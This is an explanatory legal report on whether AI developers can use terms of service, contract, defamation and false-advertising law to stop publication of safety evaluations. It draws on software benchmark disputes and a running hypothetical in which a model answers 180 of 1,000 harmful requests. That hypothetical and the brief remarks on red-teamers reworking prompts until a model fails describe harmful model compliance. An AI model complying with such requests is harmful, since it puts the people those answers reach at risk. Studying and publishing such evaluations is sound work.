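The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act as if it were one of its own rules against unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general and other state consumer protection officers can also sue to enforce it. The Act doesn't give reviewers a right to sue, but they can use it in their defense if a company sues them, because a company can't win damages under a void clause.

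It is harder to tell whom the Act protects. For sellers it uses the word "person", which in US statutes normally includes companies, but for reviewers it uses "individual". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. The law firm ZwillGen concludes in *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms* that the Act probably doesn't cover contracts between businesses.

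The Act probably doesn't cover a university or a rival lab, even if an individual professor or engineer wrote the assessment, because that individual must also be a party to the contract. If the professor accepted the terms on the university's behalf, the university is the party. The same is true of an engineer who accepted them on the lab's behalf.

A doctoral student who opens an account in her own name has a much better case. The Act's definitions don't require her to have bought the service for personal or household use, despite the word "consumer" in its title. But she would be personally liable for breaching any clause that the Act doesn't void.

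The table applies both defenses to clauses that developers use. Its entries are predictions because no court appears to have ruled on any of these clauses.

| Clause | Copyright defense | 2016 Act, if an individual holds the account |
|---|---|---|
| Luma AI: no publishing of benchmarks | Uncertain, because the clause restricts facts and not copying | Strong, unless Luma shows that the customer could really negotiate |
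| SpaceXSI: performance information is confidential | Uncertain, for the same reason | Fairly strong, since the tester produced the figures and did not obtain them from SpaceXSI |
| Fireworks AI: no benchmarking | Weak, because the clause restricts use of a service | Uncertain, because the clause bans the test and not the review |
| Google preview products: no disclosure of outputs | Fairly strong, because the clause restricts distribution of the text itself | Arguable, if the outputs are examples in a review |
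| OpenAI: no unsolicited safety testing | Weak, because the clause has a safety purpose | Doubtful, because the clause is about conduct |
| No-competition clauses | Strongest in courts that accept the defense | None, because building a product is not a review |

### European and British law

Under the EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies nearly the same test. Both laws define a consumer as an individual acting outside their trade or profession (in the UK, "wholly or mainly" outside it). Someone who tests a chatbot at home out of curiosity qualifies, but a paid researcher probably doesn't, even with a personal account. The US Act is more generous in this respect.

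Organizations get less help. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 covers some contracts between businesses, but it mainly targets clauses that limit the stronger side's liability, not clauses that restrict what the customer can say. German courts also review standard terms between businesses for fairness, so a German university may have an argument against such a clause that a UK university lacks.

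European law also provides a right to test software that is not limited to consumers. Under Article 5(3) of the EU's Software Directive, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works to find the ideas and principles behind it, provided they do so while loading, running or otherwise using the program as permitted. Article 8 voids contract terms that take this right away. The UK has equivalent provisions in its copyright statute. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied the right to a company that had studied a licensed program to write a competing one, so a rival lab can rely on it just as a university can.

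The right fits closed models poorly, though, because the university group has no copy of Developer B's model and only exchanges messages with a server. If the group downloaded an open-weight model, it would have a copy, but a court might not regard a file of weights as a computer program. The Directive also protects testing but doesn't mention publication. A tester could argue that a right to study a program includes a right to report the findings, though the text doesn't settle the point.

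### What an unenforceable clause can still do

Developer B could close the group's account even if the group had a perfect defense in court. The copyright defense defeats a claim for damages but doesn't require a company to keep serving a customer, and US antitrust law seldom does. hiQ, a data company, won an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking its access to public profiles, though the trial court rejected its antitrust claims. The group would struggle to get a similar order because it needs access to a paid API rather than public web pages.

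The 2016 Act voids clauses that impose a penalty for a review, so it might help a student with her own account if Developer B closed it under a clause that made closure the penalty for a bad review. Developer B could avoid this argument by relying on a general right to end the service, or by pointing to the 1,000 harmful requests in its logs.

A clause that a court might not enforce can still deter researchers from publishing. Henderson and Lemley write that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, claiming that the researchers had broken the terms by distilling models. They don't name the companies or the researchers, so readers can't judge how common such threats are. They also cite Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. A university's lawyers may know that a clause is unenforceable and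 still advise against publishing, because winning a lawsuit can cost far more than the study did.

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. The 2016 Act already does something similar for bans on reviews, but it protects only individuals.

Developer B could close the group's account in minutes, whereas a lawsuit would be slow and would draw attention to the sentence it wanted to suppress. Losing the account would not stop the group from publishing its 1,000 results, but it would make it hard to check whether the next version of the model still complied with 180 of the requests.

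## What happened when software vendors tried to block test results?

Software vendors banned the publication of test results long before AI developers did, and two of the resulting disputes show what might happen if Developer B sued the university group. In 2003 a New York judge ruled against a company that had told customers not to publish reviews. In 2017 a Delaware judge refused to stop the testing firm NSS Labs from publishing a poor result for a CrowdStrike security product, but NSS Labs retracted the result two years later.

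### The DeWitt clause

In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues were finishing an experimental database machine and wanted to measure its speed. No standard test existed, as DeWitt recalled in *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, so the group wrote one. It had 32 operations on made-up data, such as finding all records with a certain value or combining two tables. The group also ran the test on commercial databases and published the results with the products' names, including results showing that Oracle's database was very slow.

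DeWitt thinks the test became popular mainly because it named real products. Vendors answered with their own figures at each new release, in what he calls "benchmark wars". They also had to fix the weaknesses the test had exposed, and the large differences between products in 1983 gradually disappeared. He concedes vendors wasted some time on these fights but believes customers clearly benefited.

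The test simulated only one user at a time, so it couldn't show how well a database handles many people changing the same records. Critics led by Jim Gray, another database researcher, thought it had little to do with real applications and developed a different benchmark, which largely replaced it. DeWitt considered the replacement worse in several ways, but customers could compare the two.

Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, instead demanded that the university fire DeWitt, according to DeWitt's interview with Dyck (2002) in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*. DeWitt recalled the demand as "You have to fire this guy", but someone else had taken the call about twenty years earlier, so the exact words are uncertain. DeWitt's own chapter says only that the head of one company repeatedly complained to his department's chairman about unfair treatment. The university kept him. According to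 DeWitt, "everybody" except IBM soon added a clause forbidding customers to publish performance figures, and people in the database trade still call this a DeWitt clause.

The complaints also changed what DeWitt's group published. Its members then developed two tests for databases with many simultaneous users, but reported results for only one system to avoid starting another dispute. Vendors ignored both tests, and neither caught on. DeWitt later decided that "being gun shy was a mistake".

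### New York's case against Network Associates

Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. In a notice on its disks and download page, the company told buyers to read the license agreement and then listed "other rules and regulations" that prohibited customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without its consent.

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls. According to the court's opinion in *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, published by FindLaw, the magazine apparently asked Network Associates for permission to review its firewall, Gauntlet, and the company apparently refused. The magazine published anyway, Gauntlet did poorly, and the company protested by quoting its notice against publishing reviews without its consent. Bowman (2003) reported in *Court*, for CNET,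 that the company also demanded a retraction.

The state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued under consumer protection law, arguing that the notice was deceptive. Judge Marilyn Shafer agreed. The license agreement contained no ban on reviews and described itself as the entire agreement between the parties, so a buyer who read both the notice and the license could reasonably conclude that the "rules and regulations" came from somewhere else, such as a law. The state didn't have to show that the notice had misled any customer, only that its wording could deceive.

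Shafer permanently barred the company from selling software with that notice. She also ordered it to warn the attorney general 30 days before adding any new restriction on publishing tests or reviews. The company objected that this was a prior restraint on its own free speech, but she disagreed. The company also had to swear to how many copies it had sold with the notice, so that the court could decide on a penalty. The state had asked for 50 cents a copy.

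The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. Bowman reported that Network Associates "can't prevent people from talking about its products", but FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) points out that the court did not declare bans on reviews unenforceable in themselves. Shafer called the language "not merely unenforceable", but it appeared in a notice that contradicted the company's own contract. Luma AI and Cognition put their bans in the terms that customers accept, so a tester could not use the same argument against them.

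Network Associates defended the notice by saying that its products changed often and that a test of an old version could mislead buyers. It said that in July 2001 it had adopted new wording, which asked testers to contact the company before running a benchmark to check that they had the current version. But the state produced a license printed that September that still restricted publishing benchmarks. The company planned to appeal.

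A 2002 amendment to a model state law on software contracts went further than the court. It would make a contract term unenforceable if the term stopped customers from lawfully discussing a generally available product in public. The amendment had little effect, since only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law by early 2003. Critics also doubted that a magazine's reviewer would count as an "end-user licensee", the only kind of customer the amendment protected.

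### Permission in return for permission

Some vendors later dropped their bans voluntarily. The data company Databricks removed the clause from its terms in November 2021 and urged others to do the same in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). Databricks was advertising an official record on a standard database test at the time, so it had an obvious reason to welcome comparisons. Its competitor Snowflake then made a similar change, according to Cube's survey of vendors' terms, *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*. Plushcap's summary of that survey, under the same title, lists Oracle among the vendors that still restrict publication or require prior approval.

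Plushcap also mentions vendors that permit benchmarks but require reciprocity. Under a typical clause, a customer may publish benchmark results if it discloses enough about its method for others to repeat the test. The customer must also let the vendor test the customer's own products and publish those results.

If Developer B used such a clause, the university group would give up very little, because it has no product to test. But it would have to share its 1,000 requests and its scoring rule, and some of those requests might be unsafe to post publicly. The rival lab would have to let Developer B test its model in return, even if the lab's own terms forbade this. The lab would then have less reason to choose only the kinds of request that its own model reliably refuses, because Developer B could test that model on a different set.

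### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a report

The dispute between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs began with a private test, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's 2017 opinion in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which protects laptops and other devices from attack. NSS Labs tested security products and sold the results to buyers, and also ran confidential tests for vendors.

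In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike thought the tests were inaccurate, and more testing didn't settle the argument. Around January 2017, while the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also include Falcon in a public test. It obtained the software for this from another company instead of using CrowdStrike's copy. CrowdStrike sued on February 10, four days before NSS was due to present the results at the RSA Conference, a large security event. It asked the judge to order NSS to:

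1. stop using CrowdStrike software in any public test;
2. refrain from publishing anything about CrowdStrike, its software or its technology;
3. comply with the private contract, including by returning or destroying Falcon;
4. identify everyone to whom it had given CrowdStrike technology or information, and make sure that they returned or destroyed it.

The second order would have covered far more than the test report. Judge Sleet refused all four orders on February 13, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Judge Sleet Denies Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Preliminary Injunction* (2017). To get such an order before trial, CrowdStrike had to show that it would probably win the case and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that no later remedy could repair. The judge also weighed the harm to NSS and the public interest.

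CrowdStrike claimed that NSS had breached their private agreement, which forbade NSS to keep CrowdStrike's confidential information for use in a public test. CrowdStrike argued that the agreement ruled out a public test altogether. NSS replied that its report used only what it had learned from the separate copy, and the judge saw no convincing evidence to the contrary. The only plausible breach was NSS's alleged failure to return or destroy the software from the private test, but that failure was unrelated to a bad review, and CrowdStrike could recover money for it later.

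**Interference with another customer's contract.** Knowingly causing someone to break a contract with a third party can be unlawful. CrowdStrike said that NSS got Falcon through a customer, Constellation, whose contract prohibited access by outsiders and "any competitive analysis". NSS replied that it had never had to click through those terms. The judge found no evidence that NSS knew about Constellation's contract, and added that any breach had already happened and could no longer be prevented.

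The judge accepted that Falcon's methods of detecting threats were trade secrets, but he called CrowdStrike's claim that NSS had misappropriated any of them "tenuous at best". NSS had used black-box testing, exposing Falcon to different kinds of threat and recording how well the software handled them. The results showed how effective Falcon was without revealing how it worked. The judge had read the report himself and found no secrets in it. CrowdStrike would have had a much better argument if NSS had taken the program apart and explained which signs of an attack it checked for.

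**Irreparable harm.** CrowdStrike feared that an inaccurate ranking would damage its reputation and sales. The judge held that the wrongs CrowdStrike alleged wouldn't cause this harm, because the public report used neither the private test nor any trade secret. Even if they did, CrowdStrike could repair the damage by publicly correcting any mistakes.

The judge preferred letting CrowdStrike rebut the results to blocking them, partly because wrongly blocking publication would do more harm than wrongly allowing it. CrowdStrike could challenge a published test, but blocked results might be worthless by the time NSS won, since buyers have little interest in tests of old products. This concern is at least as strong for AI models, which developers often replace within months. The judge also agreed that NSS could hardly stay in business if any vendor that disputed a result could stop its publication.

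The judge thought a public argument would also benefit buyers by helping them decide how far to trust NSS in future. He cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act, then only two months old, to show that the public has an interest in product tests. He didn't use the Act to void any clause in NSS's contract, and he didn't need to decide whether it protected a testing company. A tester whom the Act doesn't cover could therefore still cite it as evidence of that public interest.

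### How NSS Labs lost anyway

NSS published its report during the conference. Falcon came 12th of 13 products and received a "caution" rating, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. The third-place competitor promptly advertised its rating in a press release. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, responded that NSS had run the tests improperly and with incomplete information.

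The judge had decided only that NSS could publish while the case continued. CrowdStrike hired new lawyers, rewrote its complaint and continued the case. In May 2019 the companies settled confidentially, and NSS retracted the result and apologized. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS's statement that the test was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled".

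NSS may have agreed to the retraction because it had found a real error, because it wanted to end an expensive case, or both. Testing a security product with its protective features switched off would be a serious mistake. But Tyz Law Group's *Injunction & Public Apology*, written by CrowdStrike's lawyers, says the settlement required NSS to admit that its testing was incomplete and inaccurate. In 2017 the judge had called the results "likely true", but he ruled within days and without full evidence.

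If the error was real, public rebuttal worked less well than he had hoped. Kurtz objected immediately, but NSS took more than two years to agree that the result was wrong. Until then, buyers had to decide whether to believe the vendor or the tester. NSS might have avoided the problem by letting CrowdStrike check the product's settings before the test, though CrowdStrike had refused to take part.

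NSS had also sued the security vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in California in September 2018, along with an industry body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, accusing them of conspiring to boycott it. NSS claimed that the vendors used license terms to prevent comparative testing. It also objected to the industry body's new standard, which required testers to disclose test plans to vendors in advance. NSS thought this would let vendors prepare their products for the specific threats in a test.

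In August 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* but allowed NSS to try again. The court noted that the testing standard was voluntary, that NSS was still testing without following it, and that ESET had voted against it. The standard's stated reason for advance disclosure, that tests are fairer when testers and vendors communicate, was also plausible. NSS had not properly defined the market or shown that the vendors had power in it. The court did not decide whether license bans on comparative testing can break antitrust law, because NSS had given too few facts about them.

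Accounts differ on how this case ended. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reported that NSS dropped the case instead of amending its complaint. The court's later order on legal fees, *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (2020), shows that NSS amended the complaint, then withdrew it in December 2019 before the judge could rule again. The withdrawal was "without prejudice", so NSS could have sued again. Tyz Law Group writes that it won a dismissal "with prejudice" for CrowdStrike, which would rule out a second suit, but the August 2019 order says only that NSS had voluntarily dismissed CrowdStrike from the case. No court decided whether the alleged boycott had taken place.

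According to Tyz Law Group, CrowdStrike went back to court less than a year after the settlement to enforce it, and won an injunction and legal fees. The firm doesn't explain what NSS had done or what the injunction required. CrowdStrike had failed to get an injunction in 2017, but this one was based on a promise NSS had made in the settlement.

By then NSS had become more cautious about adverse findings. In its 2019 test of similar products, it removed the names of vendors with low scores, so buyers could no longer learn from the published results which products to avoid. Its chief executive had announced the new approach, which he described as "promote, not demote", before the settlement. DeWitt's group had made much the same choice in the 1980s.

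NSS closed on October 15, 2020, and blamed Covid, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs' Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020). A former employee told SearchSecurity that the company had been running out of cash. Three years of litigation probably hurt the company, but there is no good evidence that it caused the closure.

### What would differ for an AI model served online

NSS succeeded in 2017 partly because it got Falcon from another company and never clicked to accept the terms for that copy. Someone testing a closed AI model will rarely be in that position. The university group accepted Developer B's terms itself, so Developer B could sue it directly. Borrowing another customer's account would not help much, because the group could hardly claim that it didn't know the terms.

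CrowdStrike also needed a judge to make NSS stop using its software, whereas Developer B can close the university group's account itself, perhaps before the group has a complete result to defend in court.

The reasoning on trade secrets applies much better to this case. The university group's test is also black-box testing, and no one can learn how Developer B trained the model from the number 180. A paper that published the model's hidden instructions would be harder to defend with that reasoning.

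Developer B would probably have the advantage in a rebuttal, because it could run the same requests on the same version of its model, publish its own count and explain any difference. The group could not check that count if it had lost its account or Developer B had withdrawn that version. Complete records of the requests, answers and settings would at least let other people check the scoring.

The rival lab would be in a weaker position than either NSS or the university group. In explaining why CrowdStrike's harm was not irreparable, the Delaware court contrasted the case with the earlier *Groupe SEB v. Euro-Pro*, in which a manufacturer had won an injunction against a competitor's unsubstantiated comparative claims. NSS sold test results, not a competing security product. Because the rival lab sells a competing model, Developer B would have a better chance of getting a court to stop it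 from repeating the "three times as often" claim if the lab couldn't support it with evidence.

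## Can a developer sue over what the finding says?

Developer B can sue anyone over a false statement, even someone who never accepted its terms. The three main claims under US law are defamation, product disparagement and false advertising. Developer B has very little to sue over if its model complied with 180 of the 1,000 requests and the group reports exactly that. The legal risk comes from miscounting or drawing conclusions that the count doesn't support.

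### What Developer B would have to prove

Defamation law protects the reputation of a person or company. "The model complied with 180 harmful requests" is a statement about a model, so it defames Developer B only if readers would take it as accusing the company of something, such as lying about its safety testing. Product disparagement covers false statements about the product itself. State law governs both claims, so the details vary by state. False advertising falls under the federal Lanham Act, which covers statements in "commercial advertising or promotion" about the advertiser's own product or someone else's.

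| | Defamation | Product disparagement | False advertising (Lanham Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be false | A statement of fact about the company | A statement of fact about the product | A statement of fact in advertising, which can also be literally true but misleading |
| Fault | Negligence, or actual malice if the company is a public figure | Usually actual malice, though states differ | None |
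| Loss | Harm to reputation, which courts sometimes presume | Actual financial loss, such as lost sales | Likely loss of sales or goodwill |
| Who may sue | The company | The company whose product it is | A business whose sales or reputation the advertising is likely to damage |

"Actual malice" means that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true, whether or not the publisher acted out of spite. A well-known developer that advertises the safety of its models would probably count as a public figure in a dispute about safety, but a small startup might not.

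A Massachusetts case shows how much the difference matters. In *Republishing scientific study to prospective customers isn't protected opinion*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2024) describes how a company called Advance sued YourBio for circulating a study to potential customers. The court decided that Advance was not a public figure and so had to show only negligence. Tushnet notes that the court also presumed the statements had caused damage, because they were of a kind that would hurt Advance's business. Developer B would find that presumption harder to get, because Supreme Court decisions from 1974 and 1985 require proof of actual malice for presumed damages when the subject is of public concern, as the safety of a widely used AI model surely is.

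A false-advertising claim doesn't require fault, so an honest mistake is no defense. In *Groupe SEB USA, Inc. v. Euro-Pro Operating LLC*, Judge Fisher (2014) lists five elements. The claimant must show that the defendant made a false or misleading statement about a product, that the statement deceived or tended to deceive a substantial part of the audience, that it was likely to influence purchases, that the goods crossed state lines, and that the claimant is likely to be injured. If the statement is literally false, the claimant doesn't have to prove that it deceived anyone.

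Competitors bring most false advertising cases under the Lanham Act. Bloomberg Law's *ChowNow's False Advertising Claims Against Rival Move Forward* (2026) describes a typical one, in which a California judge allowed one restaurant-ordering platform to sue another over its advertising. The Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that the Act doesn't cover consumers, even when the consumer is a business, so a hospital that bought the wrong model because of a misleading chart could not sue under it.

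Nonprofit status doesn't prevent a suit. Tushnet (2026) reports in *Abortion clinic can proceed with false advertising claims against for-profit ad agency* that a Massachusetts judge let an abortion clinic pursue a Lanham Act claim against a nonprofit "crisis pregnancy center" in March 2026. A nonprofit evaluator that also sells testing services could therefore face such a claim over its marketing.

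### An honest mistake in a review

In the leading case on product reviews, Bose sued Consumers Union, the nonprofit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, over a May 1970 review of the Bose 901 loudspeaker. The magazine had reported that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". The trial judge rejected most of Bose's complaints and held that the magazine's rating of overall sound quality was an opinion that nobody could prove true or false. But he found that the listeners had heard the sound move along the wall between the speakers, not around the room.

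Arnold Seligson, the engineer who supervised the test, testified that "about the room" meant along the wall. The judge didn't believe him and concluded that he must have known the sentence was false when he wrote it. A second judge found that Bose had lost 824 sales at a profit of $129 each, a total of $106,296, and added $9,000 for Bose's efforts to limit the damage.

An appeals court reversed the judgment, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). Seligson had chosen his words badly and then defended them badly, but this didn't prove he knew at the time that they were wrong. The Court also required appeals judges to review the evidence of actual malice independently instead of deferring to the trial judge. A tester who writes "refused" when "gave an incomplete answer" would be more accurate should be safe under this standard.

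It is less clear when the actual malice standard applies. Bose had accepted that it was a public figure, so the Supreme Court assumed that Bose had to prove actual malice and didn't decide whether every product disparagement case requires it. RCFP, a press-freedom group, notes that a federal appeals court in California declined to settle the question in *Suzuki v. Consumers Union* (2003).

The *Suzuki* case is also a warning to red teams. *Consumer Reports* had written that the Suzuki Samurai rolled over too easily. Suzuki had evidence that the testers changed the course after the car passed the usual test, and the appeals court held that a jury could find actual malice on that evidence. The parties settled in 2004. Red teamers also change their prompts until something fails, which is honest if they report it. A paper that describes the fiftieth version of a prompt as an ordinary request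 would look much worse in court.

### Disputed science

*ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013) gives researchers more protection, because it covers their conclusions as well as their choice of words. ONY and the Italian company Chiesi sold competing drugs for premature babies with underdeveloped lungs. Chiesi paid for a database comparing the drugs. Doctors who had consulted for Chiesi then reported in a peer-reviewed journal that ONY's drug "was associated with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death" than Chiesi's.

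ONY argued that the authors had left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that Chiesi's patients were healthier to begin with. It didn't allege that anyone had invented data. In *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), Judge Lynch accepted that a scientific conclusion is in principle a matter of fact, but wrote that the law should treat a disputed one more like an opinion, because other scientists can criticize the method or repeat the study, and judges are badly placed to decide who is right.

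The ruling protects a conclusion from a false-advertising claim if it meets three conditions:

1. The data are not fraudulent.
2. The author describes the data and the method accurately.
3. Scientists legitimately disagree about the subject.

The court applied the same reasoning to the claims under New York law for injurious falsehood (product disparagement) and deceptive practices. It gave the authors credit for disclosing who had paid for the study and mentioning that different doses might explain the result.

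These conditions suit AI evaluation fairly well. Researchers disagree about how to choose harmful requests and what counts as compliance, and a paper can state both choices. The university group would have a much weaker defense if it kept its scoring rule secret, because readers could not judge the conclusion for themselves.

It is unclear whether the ruling covers work that hasn't been peer reviewed. Lynch relied heavily on the way scientists argue in journals, while AI evaluators often publish preprints and blog posts. The rule refers to "a speaker or author" and doesn't mention peer review, so the group could argue that a detailed preprint qualifies. The decision also binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* supports the protection for scientific speech but criticizes the court for having further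 blurred the distinction between fact and opinion.

### Why a rival lab is more exposed

If a rival lab published the university group's paper, it could face a false-advertising claim that the group would not. Courts commonly treat a statement as advertising if it is commercial speech, aims to persuade customers to buy the speaker's product, and reaches enough of the relevant buyers. Gordon & Breach, a commercial publisher, sued two nonprofit physics societies for publishing surveys in which the societies' journals were much better value than its own. In 1994 a New York judge held that the published surveys were not advertising, but that handing out copies to librarians could be. The societies won three years later because their claims were true.

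The rival lab's technical paper would probably be on the safe side of this line, but a product launch post with the same chart would not. A post on the lab's research blog is harder to classify, especially if it links to a sign-up page.

Once a comparison counts as advertising, courts hold the advertiser to the measure it chose. In *Groupe SEB*, the makers of Shark steam irons claimed "more powerful steam" than Rowenta irons, and a footnote on the box defined steam power as grams per shot. Rowenta's distributor had an independent laboratory test three irons of each model. In one pairing, the Rowenta irons averaged 1.207 grams per shot and the Shark irons 1.157. Shark's expert instead measured the energy of the steam, which favored Shark. The court ignored that measure because the box defined steam power in grams per shot. It also ignored a survey showing that customers understood "powerful"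 in different ways.

Those averages differ by only about 4%, and one Shark iron beat all three Rowentas, so the test is poor evidence that Rowenta's iron was better. But Shark had claimed its iron was better and had no evidence for that on its own measure. Fisher wrote that a court may treat a completely unsubstantiated claim as false. Shark had to cover the claims on its boxes with stickers.

Writing "tests show" also makes an advertiser's claim easier to challenge. A claimant normally has to prove that a statement is false, but many courts let a claimant defeat a "tests show" claim by proving that the tests were too unreliable to support it or measured something else. Developer B would not need to run 1,000 requests of its own. It could argue that the rival lab chose requests the lab's own model was good at refusing, so the test could not support a general claim about safety.

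The closest case to the rival lab's situation is Eastman Chemical's lawsuit against two related companies over claims about Tritan, an Eastman plastic used in bottles. The companies had reported in a scientific journal that many plastics release chemicals that act like estrogen. One of them, PlastiPure, sold alternatives and made similar claims about Tritan in a sales brochure. A jury found the advertising false, and in 2014 the federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld an order against repeating it. The companies argued that the science was in dispute, but the court replied that Eastman had sued over claims made to customers and not over the article.

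This is hard to reconcile with *ONY*, where Chiesi had also used the article in promotional material. One difference is that ONY never alleged that the material misstated the article, and Lynch said that made the case much easier than one about distorted findings. The advertising lawyer Thomas Morrison, in *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving "Scientific Debates"*, thought *ONY*'s central holding was sound but worried about its "rather sweeping language". A lab that quotes its own paper accurately, with the qualifications, has a good argument in New York, but the same argument is doubtful in Texas.

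Developer B could lose even if the chart were false. In the Second Circuit's *Apotex Inc. v. Acorda Therapeutics, Inc.* (2016), a drug company lost its claim over a rival's graph because it hadn't shown that the graph would affect purchases. Developer B would have an easier time proving this about a chart of harmful answers, since its customers would have an obvious reason to care about them.

### Early dismissal under anti-SLAPP laws

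A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant to silence a critic through the cost and worry of defending it. California's anti-SLAPP law lets the defendant ask for dismissal near the start. The defendant must first show that the claim concerns speech on a public issue, and the claimant must then produce enough evidence to show that it could win. The court normally pauses the exchange of evidence until it rules on the request, and a defendant who wins dismissal recovers its legal fees. This could shorten a suit against a university group with a sound paper from years to months.

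The rival lab may get no such help. The law has an exception for businesses that make factual statements about their own or a competitor's products to promote sales, when the audience is customers or people likely to influence them. A sales chart fits that description almost exactly. The exception does not cover people who publish ideas in a book or academic journal, so the lab's researchers would have a better argument for a journal article.

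Private reports can also fall outside California's anti-SLAPP law. In *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), a company that rates websites for advertisers had told its paying clients that FilmOn's sites carried pirated or adult material. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the law because the company had sent the reports confidentially, for profit, and without taking part in public debate. An evaluator who sells a confidential comparison of AI models could be denied the law's protection for the same reasons.

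California's anti-SLAPP law also doesn't apply to federal claims, so Developer B has good reason to sue under the Lanham Act, which doesn't require proof of fault. It can do so only if the finding appeared in advertising, and an ordinary university research paper usually won't qualify.

### Suits and complaints from 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent dispute over competing AI products ended without resolving these questions. OpenEvidence and Doximity both offer AI tools that answer doctors' medical questions. In June 2025, OpenEvidence sued Doximity, mainly over alleged theft of trade secrets. Doximity responded with its own suit, accusing OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims and spreading misinformation to harm Doximity and lure away its employees (Van Alstin, *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat*). By November, two competitors were accusing OpenEvidence of a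 campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. In October 2026, Hughes reported that the two companies had settled (*OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

OpenEvidence had also sued Pathway Medical, a smaller competitor. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that Pathway responded by accusing OpenEvidence of itself opening accounts under false pretenses to benchmark Pathway's product. No court ruled on that accusation either. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity had bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Van Alstin writes that a judge had dismissed it in June, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary dismissal four months later.

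While the main case was still pending, OpenEvidence responded in the press to an unfavorable comparison by independent researchers. In July 2026, a group that included researchers at Stanford and Harvard released NOHARM, which tested medical AI tools and general models on 1,100 real clinical cases. The scoring for patient harm used about 13,000 annotations by doctors. Doximity's tool came first. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not allow "re-tests" by AIs with perfect memories, and pointed out that the study was "not even peer-reviewed" (*A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, 2026).

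Nadler's point about re-tests is serious if accurate, because a system that has seen the questions before may do better on them. It is also the kind of argument over method that *ONY* leaves to scientists. Readers could weigh it within weeks of the study's release, whereas the loudspeaker case took well over a decade.

A current case about advertising software shows how publishing test results can lead to a lawsuit. DoubleVerify sells tools meant to keep bots from viewing its clients' online ads. In 2025 the research company Adalytics published a report on how often such tools fail, and DoubleVerify sued for defamation, injurious falsehood and false advertising. It alleged, among other things, that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots the report presented as ads from DoubleVerify's customers had no apparent connection to those customers. In 2026 a judge let most of the claims proceed (Tushnet,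 2026, *Despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). The court has not found that the report was false.

Journalists have faced similar suits. ShotSpotter, which sells a system that uses microphones and software to detect gunfire, sued VICE for $300 million in 2021 over an article about its evidence in criminal cases. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022.

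### European and British rules

EU law on comparative advertising is stricter than the Lanham Act in some ways. Under a 2006 directive, an advertisement that identifies a competitor must not mislead, and must objectively compare features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". It must not discredit or denigrate the competitor. Courts can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims, and can treat unproven claims as inaccurate.

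A rival lab could easily meet the first two of those four requirements, since harmful answers matter to customers. It would have more trouble making its comparison "verifiable" if it kept its requests secret for safety reasons. In a case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice required the advertiser to tell its audience where to find the details of the comparison. A set of requests drawn from the lab's own strongest areas would not be "representative". The UK has kept similar rules.

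A university paper that doesn't promote anything falls outside the directive but is still subject to national defamation law. The EU's 2024 anti-SLAPP directive gives some protection against abusive suits. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and they can require claimants to provide security for the defendant's costs and penalize those who bring abusive suits. Member states had until May 7, 2026 to put these rules into national law.

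The directive applies only to disputes with a cross-border element, such as a suit by a US developer against a German university. It also requires EU courts to refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU if the suit would count as manifestly unfounded or abusive under local law. But it protects only speech on matters of public interest, which according to its preamble doesn't normally include advertising and marketing, so the rival lab's sales material is unprotected in Europe too.

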